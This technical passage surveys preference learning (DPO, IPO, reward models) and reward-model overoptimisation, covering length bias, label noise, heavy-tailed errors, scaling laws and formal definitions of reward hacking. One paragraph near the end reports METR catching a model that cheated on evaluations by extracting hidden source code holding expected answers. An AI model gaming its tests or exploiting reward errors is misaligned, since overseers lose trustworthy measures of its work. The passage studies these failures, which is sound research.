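Azar and colleagues identified this fault in 2023. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts, they argued that removing the reward model also removes an important source of regularisation. Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the policy's chance of winning a comparison instead of its estimated utility, again with a KL penalty, whose strength is $\tau$. Its loss has a finite target:

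$$L_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}-\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

With $\tau$ and $\beta$ both set to 1, the two methods lead to these policies:

| Result | Probability of A under DPO | Probability of A under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| A wins 1 of 1 | Tends to 100 per cent | 62 per cent |
| A wins 10 of 10 | Tends to 100 per cent | 62 per cent |
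| A wins 7 of 10 | 70 per cent | 55 per cent |

According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Azar and colleagues showed in a small synthetic experiment that DPO can overfit where IPO doesn't.

IPO achieves this by setting the same target margin for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this exaggerates small differences in utility and shrinks large ones. IPO also treats one win out of one the same as ten out of ten, although the second is much stronger evidence. And because the target is relative to the reference policy, the trained policy can fit a comparison perfectly and still produce the loser more often than the winner. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the condition for this. For example, if the reference policy produces the loser three times as often as the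 winner and $\tau$ is 1, the loss reaches zero while the trained policy still produces the loser 1.8 times as often. IPO is therefore a poor choice for recovering a utility function, though this behaviour may be acceptable to a developer who wants a policy that stays close to the reference policy.

### Many functions that fit equally well

Neural networks learn their features during training, so their loss isn't convex and the theorems about linear models are only a guide. Even in a linear model, much of the estimate doesn't come from the judgements. Every update is a multiple of some difference in features, and 800 comparisons give at most 800 independent differences. If a developer trains only a final layer of 2,048 weights without a penalty, the weights keep their initial values in at least 1,248 independent directions. When two answers differ only in those directions, the random initial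 weights determine which one gets the higher estimate.

When a developer trains the whole network, the architecture and the earlier training on text also affect the estimate, because they determine which features exist and how strongly each one varies. The network may represent an answer's length or tone very clearly but barely represent a subtle error in the answer's reasoning. Two networks can then fit the same comparisons equally well but give different scores to a long, confident answer that is wrong.

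Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that for classes of functions like neural networks, a loss close to its minimum guarantees nothing about the ranking. Their proof uses two answers so similar that no function in the class can separate them by more than a tiny margin. If that margin is 0.01, the lowest possible loss is 0.688. A function that rates the answers equally has a loss of 0.693, which is almost as low, but it doesn't put the better answer first, and the proof counts this tie as an error. The result describes a worst case, and most answers this similar are equally good anyway, but it matters when two programs differ only by one wrong line.

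### Pairs that look alike

Ordinary training neglects exactly such pairs, as Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) show in *When Distance Distracts*. A typical reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers $h$, its *representation*, and takes a weighted sum of them. For the weights in that sum, the size of the update from one comparison is

$$\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\|h_w-h_l\|$$

Suppose the model is equally wrong about two pairs, and the distance between representations is 1 in one pair and 10 in the other. The distant pair changes the weights 10 times as much. It changes its own margin 100 times as much, because the margin is the weights multiplied by the same difference in representation. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound, but when they measured pairs with the same prediction error, the gradient also grew with distance. It was smallest on average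 for reasoning problems, where a correct and a flawed solution often look almost the same.

Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its two representations, relative to a running average. They trained two small language models as reward models on two datasets of 80,000 comparisons each and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known answers:

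| Starting model and dataset | Overall accuracy, standard and NormBT | Reasoning accuracy, standard and NormBT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 and 73.6 per cent | 75.4 and 80.7 per cent |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2 and 77.0 per cent | 71.7 and 76.9 per cent |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6 and 80.1 per cent | 77.5 and 80.7 per cent |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 80.3 and 81.5 per cent | 67.1 and 74.6 per cent |

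The overall gains are small and come mostly from reasoning, as the explanation predicts. Without the running average, the first model's overall accuracy dropped to 67.8 per cent, more than 4 points below standard training. Adding each winner's margin to the loss didn't reliably help, which Xie and colleagues attribute to possible noise in the margins.

Mohri and Zhong recommend almost the opposite for similar pairs. They would require a minimum margin between the winner and the loser but reduce it when the two answers are close in meaning, so that the model doesn't learn spurious differences between them. Which advice is better depends on why the representations are close, which can't be determined from the distance alone. Forcing interchangeable answers apart adds noise, but the pair deserves more weight if the representations are close because they fail to capture a decisive error.

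### Length and style

In open preference datasets, the longer answer wins 56 to 63 per cent of the time, according to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). If two answers differ only in length and the longer one wins 60 per cent of the time, the correct fitted margin is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$, which a modest difference in quality would outweigh. But reward models trained on such data amplify this mild imbalance, and their rewards become strongly correlated with length. Separable data could explain this, because when the data are separable, the win rate of longer answers does not limit the weight on length.

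Wang and colleagues measured the effect with RM-Bench, a test that presents right and wrong answers in three styles, from short and plain to long and elaborately formatted. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 comparisons. It picked the right answer 70.6 per cent of the time when both answers had the same style, 87.6 per cent when the right answer had the more elaborate style, and 42.4 per cent when the wrong answer did, which is worse than guessing.

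They then tried to remove the bias without collecting any new comparisons. To estimate how each training pair affected accuracy on the three kinds of test, they made many small random changes to the trained network and recorded which losses rose and fell together. From these estimates they calculated a weight for every pair, designed to help when style was misleading and to hurt when it was a useful clue. About 5 per cent of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the winner and the loser. Finally they trained the model again on the reweighted data and averaged the results over five runs:

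| Test | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer has the more elaborate style | 87.6 per cent | 73.6 per cent |
| Same style | 70.6 per cent | 69.1 per cent |
| Wrong answer has the more elaborate style | 42.4 per cent | 56.6 per cent |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 per cent | 76.0 per cent |

The reweighting made the model much less dependent on style but no better at recognising right answers when style gave no clue. On harmless requests about sensitive subjects, where the right response is to answer rather than refuse, accuracy also fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent when the right response had the more elaborate style. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a much shorter refusal. The method had given these pairs less weight, apparently in part because of their length. Restoring their original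 weights recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy without weakening the main effect.

The same weights also raised accuracy with misleading style in other Gemma models, by 16.0 points for a smaller model and 13.6 for a larger one. The gain was only 2.8 points for a Llama model of similar size to the original, so the effect of a set of comparisons depends partly on the model trained on them. The evaluation somewhat favours the method, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to test them, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

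Another option is to add comparisons between equally good answers that differ only in surface features. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Moya and colleagues that, for a simple class of models, adding such pairs reduces reliance on those features. In the example with accuracy and length, the pairs would push the weight on length towards zero.

### Random mistakes in the labels

Random labelling errors harm the fit much less than errors that follow a pattern, because they shrink the fitted margins without changing their order. Suppose a quarter of all labels are reversed at random. A true margin of 1 then produces a fitted margin of 0.47, and a true margin of 3 produces 0.98. No fitted margin can exceed 1.10, because the better answer can't win more than 75 per cent of its comparisons.

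Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study how many comparisons it takes to overcome such reversals. They assume that the examples form two clusters in the network's representation, with opposite preferences, and that training stops early, as it usually does in practice. If the clusters are far enough apart and the data are plentiful, errors on new examples stay close to zero until the share of reversed labels nears one half. When the clusters are harder to separate, the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to

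$$\frac{1}{(1-2\epsilon)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of reversed labels. By this rule, a dataset with a quarter of its labels reversed needs about 4 times as many comparisons as a clean one, and a dataset with 40 per cent reversed needs 25 times as many.

Im and Li tested this by training Llama models to recognise statements that express a given attitude, reversing between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels, and averaging the results over ten runs. In the 8-billion-parameter model, statements about willingness to make acausal trades were easy to separate, with a distance of 18.3 between the average representations of the two classes. Statements about a desire to remove safety precautions were harder, with a distance of 5.1. The model stayed accurate at higher rates of reversal for the first attitude than for the second. A version already trained to follow instructions separated both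 attitudes more clearly and stayed accurate with more noise, while a smaller model did worse on both measures. The pattern was the same for DPO, IPO and a third loss.

Pretraining can therefore make up for a lot of random error. But sorting statements by attitude is simpler than judging long answers, and reversing labels at random doesn't simulate a bias that judges share.

### Whether training favours the intended function

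If many functions fit the judgements, training may not find the one the developer had in mind. In his 2020 essay *Alignment by Default*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a reason to think it might. To predict huge amounts of data, a network has to form concepts that capture the regularities in it. If human values are one of these regularities, the network may have a usable concept of them before anyone collects any judgements. The judgements then only have to identify this concept, which should take much less data than teaching it from scratch. Wentworth thought this plausible, but put the chance that it would produce aligned AI at only about 10 per cent.

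Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that human raters make systematic, predictable errors. The function that best predicts their judgements therefore includes those errors, and assigns extra utility to outcomes that raters would wrongly approve of.

Both can be right about what a pretrained network contains, since it could have one concept of a good answer and another of an answer that raters would choose. They then disagree about which concept the feedback selects, which depends partly on the amount of data. In the earlier example, judges overrate B by 1.5 because of its length. On comparisons of A and B, a function that includes this bias has an average loss 0.27 lower than the true utility. After 10 comparisons, the evidence favours the biased function by a factor of about 15, and a network that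 strongly favoured the true concept from the start might still settle on it. After 100 comparisons, the factor is in the hundreds of billions. Even if the longer of two equally good answers wins only 60 per cent of the time, 1,000 such comparisons favour a function that includes the bias by a factor of more than 500 million. Gradient descent doesn't weigh functions in exactly this way, but with tens of thousands of comparisons, the network is very likely to learn a predictable error.

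The results on length and style support Yudkowsky's claim about what training produces. A reward model trained in the standard way usually scored the wrong answer higher when that answer was more elaborate. The fit was arguably worse than he describes, because reward models amplify the raters' preference for length rather than just reproducing it.

There is some support for Wentworth too. Im and Li found that networks with clearer representations need less reliable feedback, as one would expect if feedback mainly points to concepts the network already has. However, their labels contained only random errors, and Yudkowsky's argument is about systematic errors. The reweighting experiment is more relevant. The same network learned to rely much less on style from nearly the same judgements, so its pretrained features didn't force it to adopt the raters' bias. But Wang and colleagues could only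 calculate the right weights because they had a benchmark that identified the correct answer regardless of style. There is no such benchmark for a bias that nobody has noticed, or for a question whose correct answer is disputed.

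## Optimising a policy against the estimate

Random errors in the estimate can be harmful even though, unlike a shared bias, they average out to zero over many answers. A policy trained on the estimate produces the answers with the highest estimates, and an answer can have a high estimate either because it is good or because random error raised its estimate.

### Selecting for error

Suppose the true utilities of a model's possible answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for each answer is its true utility plus an independent error drawn from the same bell curve. We draw 100 answers and keep the one with the highest estimate.

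The variances of utility and error add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's estimate averages 3.55. Its true utility averages only half that, 1.77. The other half is error, because utility and error vary equally and the winner is chosen by their sum.

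Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If the true utility $V$ and the error $X$ are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, an answer with estimate $\hat u$ has an expected true utility of

$$E[V\mid\hat u]=\hat u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

With errors half as large, the winner of 100 has an average estimate of 2.80 and an average true utility of 2.24. With errors twice as large, the figures are 5.61 and 1.12. A developer who knew both variances could use this rule to correct the forecast. The correction wouldn't change which answer is chosen, because shrinking every estimate by the same factor leaves their order unchanged.

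Now suppose the errors follow Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. Typical errors are only slightly larger than before. Half of all errors lie within 0.82 of zero, compared with 0.67 for the bell curve. But about one error in 200 exceeds 10, which would practically never happen with the bell curve.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence | Estimate, bell-curve errors | True utility, bell-curve errors | Estimate, t-distributed errors | True utility, t-distributed errors |
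|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 4.1 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 12.6 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 40 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 125 | 0.04 |

With normally distributed errors, the true utility keeps rising as the number of draws grows, though the estimate overstates it by more and more. With t-distributed errors, the true utility peaks at about 0.7 with around 10 draws, then falls back towards the average for an answer chosen at random. Drawing 10,000 answers gives a lower true utility than the 0.31 from drawing two.

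The difference comes from the most likely cause of a very high estimate. Under the bell curve, a utility of 3 with an error of 3 is far more probable than a utility of 0 with an error of 6, so a high estimate is evidence of a good answer. Under the t-distribution, one huge error is more probable than a moderately large utility combined with a moderately large error. An estimate of 40 almost certainly comes from an error of about 40, and the answer is barely better than average.

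*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both patterns in a more general form. The results concern the average true utility of answers whose estimates exceed a threshold, as that threshold rises. If the errors are independent of utility and their tail is sufficiently heavier than utility's, the average returns to that of the reference policy. If the errors are independent and very large ones become rare fast enough, the average grows without limit, provided that true utility has no upper limit. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

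### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Developers use the KL penalty, with its strength $\beta$, to keep the policy where the estimate is accurate. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0$$

Their first theorem says that if estimates under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average estimate as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of answers with estimates above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Since those estimates are all above $t$, the average rises by roughly $c$ or more. For a large $t$, the KL divergence is approximately

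$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\hat u>t)}$$

The logarithm grows more slowly than $t$ when the tail is heavy, so the whole expression shrinks to zero. In the example with t-distributed errors and $c=1$, the figures are:

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Rise in average estimate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | about 2 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 2 | 0.0009 |
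| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2 | 0.00001 |

With bell-curve errors, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 1 nat.

Average true utility can't rise as much as the estimate does. A second theorem shows that if true utility is light-tailed, its average can change only slightly when the KL divergence is small. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the change is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is 0.04 for the policy in the second row. Kwa and colleagues extend the argument to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text.

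The theorems prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. In the second row, the reference policy produces an answer above the threshold about once in 200 million attempts, and a training method that learns from its own samples can't reinforce an answer it has never sampled. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the estimate and the KL divergence would grow together.

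For light-tailed errors, they prove that weakening the KL penalty raises average true utility without limit, provided that errors are independent of true utility and true utility has no upper limit. This result seems to require lighter tails than their definition of "light-tailed" does. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $e^{-x}$, which meets their definition, and true utility follows a standard normal distribution. As the penalty's weight $\beta$ falls towards 1, the best policy's average estimate grows without limit, but its average true utility approaches only 1.

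### What measurements of the tails can show

Whether this matters in practice depends on the errors of real reward models. Nobody can observe those errors directly, so Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards, which would normally be heavy-tailed if the errors were.

Starling 7B-alpha, a medium-sized open reward model, scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Its rewards roughly followed a bell curve, as did a smaller model's rewards for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's rewards for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but a chat model rarely produces such strings.

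Sampling rarely produces extreme rewards, so they also searched directly for token sequences with a high reward. The best one they found scored about 2.2, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A policy that produced this sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model, but its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher. If the errors were heavy-tailed, such a policy could gain much more reward with a much smaller divergence.

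The evidence covers only two reward models and one search method. A sample of 16,000 texts has a 73 per cent chance of missing a kind of error that occurs once in 50,000 texts, but optimisation may well find it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find much higher rewards. They also point out that the reassuring theorem requires the errors to be independent of true utility, which they probably are not.

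### Errors that depend on utility

Light-tailed errors can do as much damage as heavy-tailed ones if they fall on the wrong answers. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true utility follows the standard bell curve. The estimate is exact for answers with a utility below −1 or above 1, while the rest have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero at every level of utility. Yet the very highest estimates nearly all belong to the mediocre answers, so even extreme selection can't push the average true utility above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better of the mediocre answers need a smaller error to reach a given estimate.)

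The error is even more harmful when it favours bad answers. Answer D, for example, has a true utility of −2 but won its only comparison. Suppose the reference policy gives each of A, B and C 33 per cent of the time and D 1 per cent. The estimate is correct for A, B and C but is 3 for D. It still has a high correlation with true utility, 0.83, across the reference policy's answers.

Best-of-n then works well at first. A single draw has an average true utility of 0.97, and the best of six has 1.68, because a batch of six usually contains A and seldom contains D. With 100 draws, D appears in 63 per cent of batches and is chosen whenever it does, so the average falls to −0.54. With 1,000 draws, it is almost exactly −2. No error here is larger than 5, so the tail is as light as possible, but the true utility still ends far below its starting point.

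In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error's distribution determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error and the goal are independent, and finds that the relationship between them also matters. In one of its examples of the strong form, large errors occur mainly where the goal is poorly met, as with D.

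### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimisation systematically. Tracking true utility throughout training would require fresh human judgements at every stage, which would be very expensive. So they replaced the people with a *gold model*, a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the true utility.

Gao and colleagues labelled 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model, always marking the answer with the higher gold-model score as the better one. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each reward model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The labels contained no noise, so any error came from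 the limited data and the smaller networks.

The reward model's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and gold scores measured from the reference policy's average, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The second peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and declines more gently. It returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

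Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small distances, because its slope at zero is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the reward models' own scores.

The earlier bell-curve example accounts for the first term of these formulas. In every row of that table, the true utility is between 0.92 and 0.95 times $d$, so it rises almost linearly with $d$ and does not decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the reward model becoming less reliable on answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might always be better within the training data but not beyond it.

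This decline appears to conflict with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured. They think the most likely explanation is that errors and utility are related, since selecting for overrated answers may also select for features that make answers worse. Another possible explanation is that the reward models Gao and colleagues used, which were not public, had heavier tails.

### What changes the curve

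Gao and colleagues varied the set-up to see what affects the rise and fall:

- Larger reward models led to higher gold scores and a slower decline. Under best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters. Under reinforcement learning, only $\beta$ changed.
- More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, whereas four times as many comparisons helped a great deal.
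- A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. It peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, although one might expect a more capable policy to exploit errors sooner.
- A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

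Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the reference policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so KL divergence isn't a suitable measure for comparing the amount of optimisation in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against the reward model's scores instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The design leaves out labellers' own errors, which a real reward model would learn in addition to the errors measured here. The gold model and the reward models also shared an architecture and a family of pretrained networks, so their errors may have been more alike than those of a network and a person.

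### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO and IPO give the policy no separate reward model to exploit, but their results still rise and then fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested both methods and a third, SLiC, which stops pushing the winner and loser apart once the gap reaches a fixed size. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty. As a proxy for the true utility, they had GPT-4 compare the summaries with ones people had written.

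For all three methods, weakening the penalty first raised the win rate, then lowered it. When the penalty was weak, the largest models usually did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. IPO declined the least, with little or no decline for the largest model. This is consistent with IPO having a finite target for each comparison, which DPO lacks.

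Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, and a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so the experiment doesn't favour either formula over the other. The reinforcement learning curve had half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the decline occurs because many policies fit the same comparisons. Suppose judges compare only A and B, and each wins once. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the new policy does too. A policy that produces A and B half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that produces them equally rarely and nearly always produces D, which the judges never compared.

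When small networks were trained on a single comparison in an artificial task, all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. With a separate reward model, a wrong estimate for D does no harm unless the policy generates D, but DPO's estimate is defined by the policy's own probabilities, so a wrong estimate means that the policy already gives D the wrong probability.

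GPT-4's verdicts aren't the true utility either, and a policy might exploit GPT-4's biases. If GPT-4 shared the preferences of the labellers who supplied the training data, its biases would be more likely to hide a decline than to create one. Length doesn't fully explain the overoptimisation, because a version of DPO that corrects for length also overoptimised.

### Larger gold models and judges that reason

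Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They confirmed that the gain first grows with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. They also gave a formula for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues lacked.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also used judges that give their verdicts in text. They trained a gold model of 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as better. The model agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of new pairs. It then supplied training data for smaller judges. These picked the better of two stories while a policy was trained to write stories, using a form of DPO with fresh answers at every step. Some judges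 gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

At every size, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold model on a fixed set of stories more often than the judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. With judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 rating points and fell to 501 by the end, below the 542 that a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge had reached by then.

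Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well. The newer result counts against using agreement on a fixed set of answers to predict how well a judge will withstand optimisation, at least when comparing judges of different kinds. The answers the judge scores change as the policy changes, and a few errors in a direction the policy can exploit matter more than many scattered ones. Larger judges helped, as in the earlier work, even when they were larger than the policy.

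Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so they don't claim that reasoning caused the difference. When they repeated part of the evaluation with a different learned judge, the results were inconclusive.

Current systems also exploit the way evaluators score them. METR (2026), which tests AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that the model can complete tasks of 11.3 hours half the time if cheating counts as failure, and tasks of over 270 hours if it counts as success, but it considers neither figure robust. This case is relevant to optimisation but not to preference learning, because the scores came from a program rather than a utility learned from comparisons.

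### Utilities that never conflict

One might hope to find an estimate that is wrong in places but safe to optimise as hard as one likes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when this is possible. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true utility of policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its average estimated utility. The two utilities are *hackable* if some pair of policies satisfies

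$$\hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi')<J(\pi)$$

If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*, and raising the estimate can never lower the true utility.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. An estimate that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. An estimate that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. This estimate ignores the kitchen, but the kitchen alone is never worth more than a room the estimate counts.

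This safety disappears if the robot can randomise its actions. Cleaning only the attic has an estimate of 1 and a true utility of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic with probability 0.9 has a lower estimate, 0.9, but a higher true utility, 1.9. Moving from the second policy to the first therefore raises the estimate but lowers the true utility.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes small changes in every direction, two utilities are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. An average utility is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the outcomes, so it changes at a constant rate in any given direction. Outside those two exceptions, moving in some direction raises one average and lowers the other.

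In the running example, suppose the estimate is (2, 1.5, 0) instead of (2, 1, 0). The three answers are still in the right order, but always giving B now scores higher than giving A 60 per cent of the time and C otherwise, while under the true utility it scores lower. If policies can mix the three answers freely, a non-constant estimate is unhackable only if it equals the true utility up to scale and an additive constant. Even under ideal conditions, unlimited comparisons could reveal the true utility only up to that scale and constant.

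Restricting the policies to a finite list helps. If the only options are to give A every time, B every time or C every time, the estimate (2, 1.5, 0) is unhackable because only the order of the values matters. Restricting the policies to those with nearly the highest estimate, or to those that are almost deterministic, doesn't help because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true utility and almost any finite list of policies, there is an unhackable estimate that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true utility. They construct it by gradually changing the true utility until two of the policies tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem, which fails if the outcome probabilities of all the policies lie along a single line. Any non-constant utility then rises steadily in one direction along the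 line, so any two such utilities rank the policies either identically or in opposite order. Even the corrected theorem proves only that an unhackable estimate exists, and gives no reason to expect that fitting a model to comparisons will produce one.

The definition also makes an estimate hackable for very small errors. An estimate of (2, 1.01, 0) is hackable, but increasing estimated utility can never lower true utility by as much as 0.01. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge another problem, that the definition treats both kinds of disagreement alike. A policy with a low estimate and a high true utility usually does no harm, because optimisation is unlikely to find it. They stress that a hackable estimate is far from certain to lead to bad behaviour.

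*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of hacking that is closer to what developers worry about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the estimate must correlate with true utility under the reference policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the estimate has lower true utility than the reference policy. By this definition, the estimate (2, 1.5, 0) is harmless, since the policy that maximises it always gives A. The estimate that rates D at 3 is hackable despite its correlation of 0.83, because maximising it lowers average true utility from 0.97 to −2.

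Neither definition makes a learned estimate safe to optimise without limit. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must prevent reward hacking by restricting the set of policies or limiting how far they optimise.

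## Matching the amount of optimisation to the amount of feedback

How far a developer can usefully optimise depends on how many comparisons the estimate is based on. The earlier curves show a rise and then a fall as KL divergence grows, but not how the peak moves as the number of comparisons increases. Aouad and colleagues, whose gold-model experiment confirmed the initial rise, derive a formula that accounts for both KL divergence and the number of comparisons.

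### Two limits on the gain

In the model, each possible answer has a true utility drawn independently from a normal distribution, which we can scale to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each answer is admissible for a given prompt with probability $p$, whatever its utility. Judges compare $M$ pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the utilities or of which answers will be admissible. The reference policy chooses among admissible answers without any information about utility, so its average true utility is 0. The optimised policy can use the comparisons and the set of admissible answers, but it may move at most $K$ nats from the reference policy on average. Its average true utility, $\Delta$, is also its gain over the reference policy.

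The KL budget limits the gain through a standard inequality, which holds for any positive number $t$:

$$t\,\Delta\ \leq\ K+\log E_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{tu}\big]$$

The last term averages $e^{tu}$ over the reference policy's answers. If $u$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of this average is $t^2/2$, so $\Delta\leq K/t+t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest when $t=\sqrt{2K}$, which gives $\Delta\leq\sqrt{2K}$.

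The data impose a separate limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and an answer that nobody has compared has an expected utility of 0, because the utilities are independent. So the policy can't gain more than the average of $Z$, the highest utility among the admissible answers that judges compared, or 0 if all of those are below average. The exponential of the largest of several numbers is at most the sum of their exponentials, and on average at most $2pM$ of the compared answers are admissible. Therefore

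$$E\big[e^{tZ}\big]\ \leq\ 1+2pM\,e^{t^2/2}\ \leq\ (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2/2}$$

Since $t\,E[Z]$ is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side, $\Delta\leq\log(1+2pM)/t+t/2$. Choosing the best $t$ again, and combining the two limits, gives

$$\Delta\ \leq\ \sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

This argument does not depend on how accurate the judges are, so the ceiling is the same for error-free and Bradley–Terry judges. The table shows what the ceiling implies when every answer is admissible ($p=1$).

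| Comparisons | KL divergence beyond which the data set the limit | Ceiling on the gain | Gain from one simple design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 nats | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 nats | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| 100,000,000 | 19.1 nats | 6.2 | 3.9 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the ceiling by less than one standard deviation. The last column is based on a design in which error-free judges compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and the policy picks the best. Aouad and colleagues use this design to prove that the ceiling has roughly the right form. As the budgets grow, the design's gain comes within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the ceiling.

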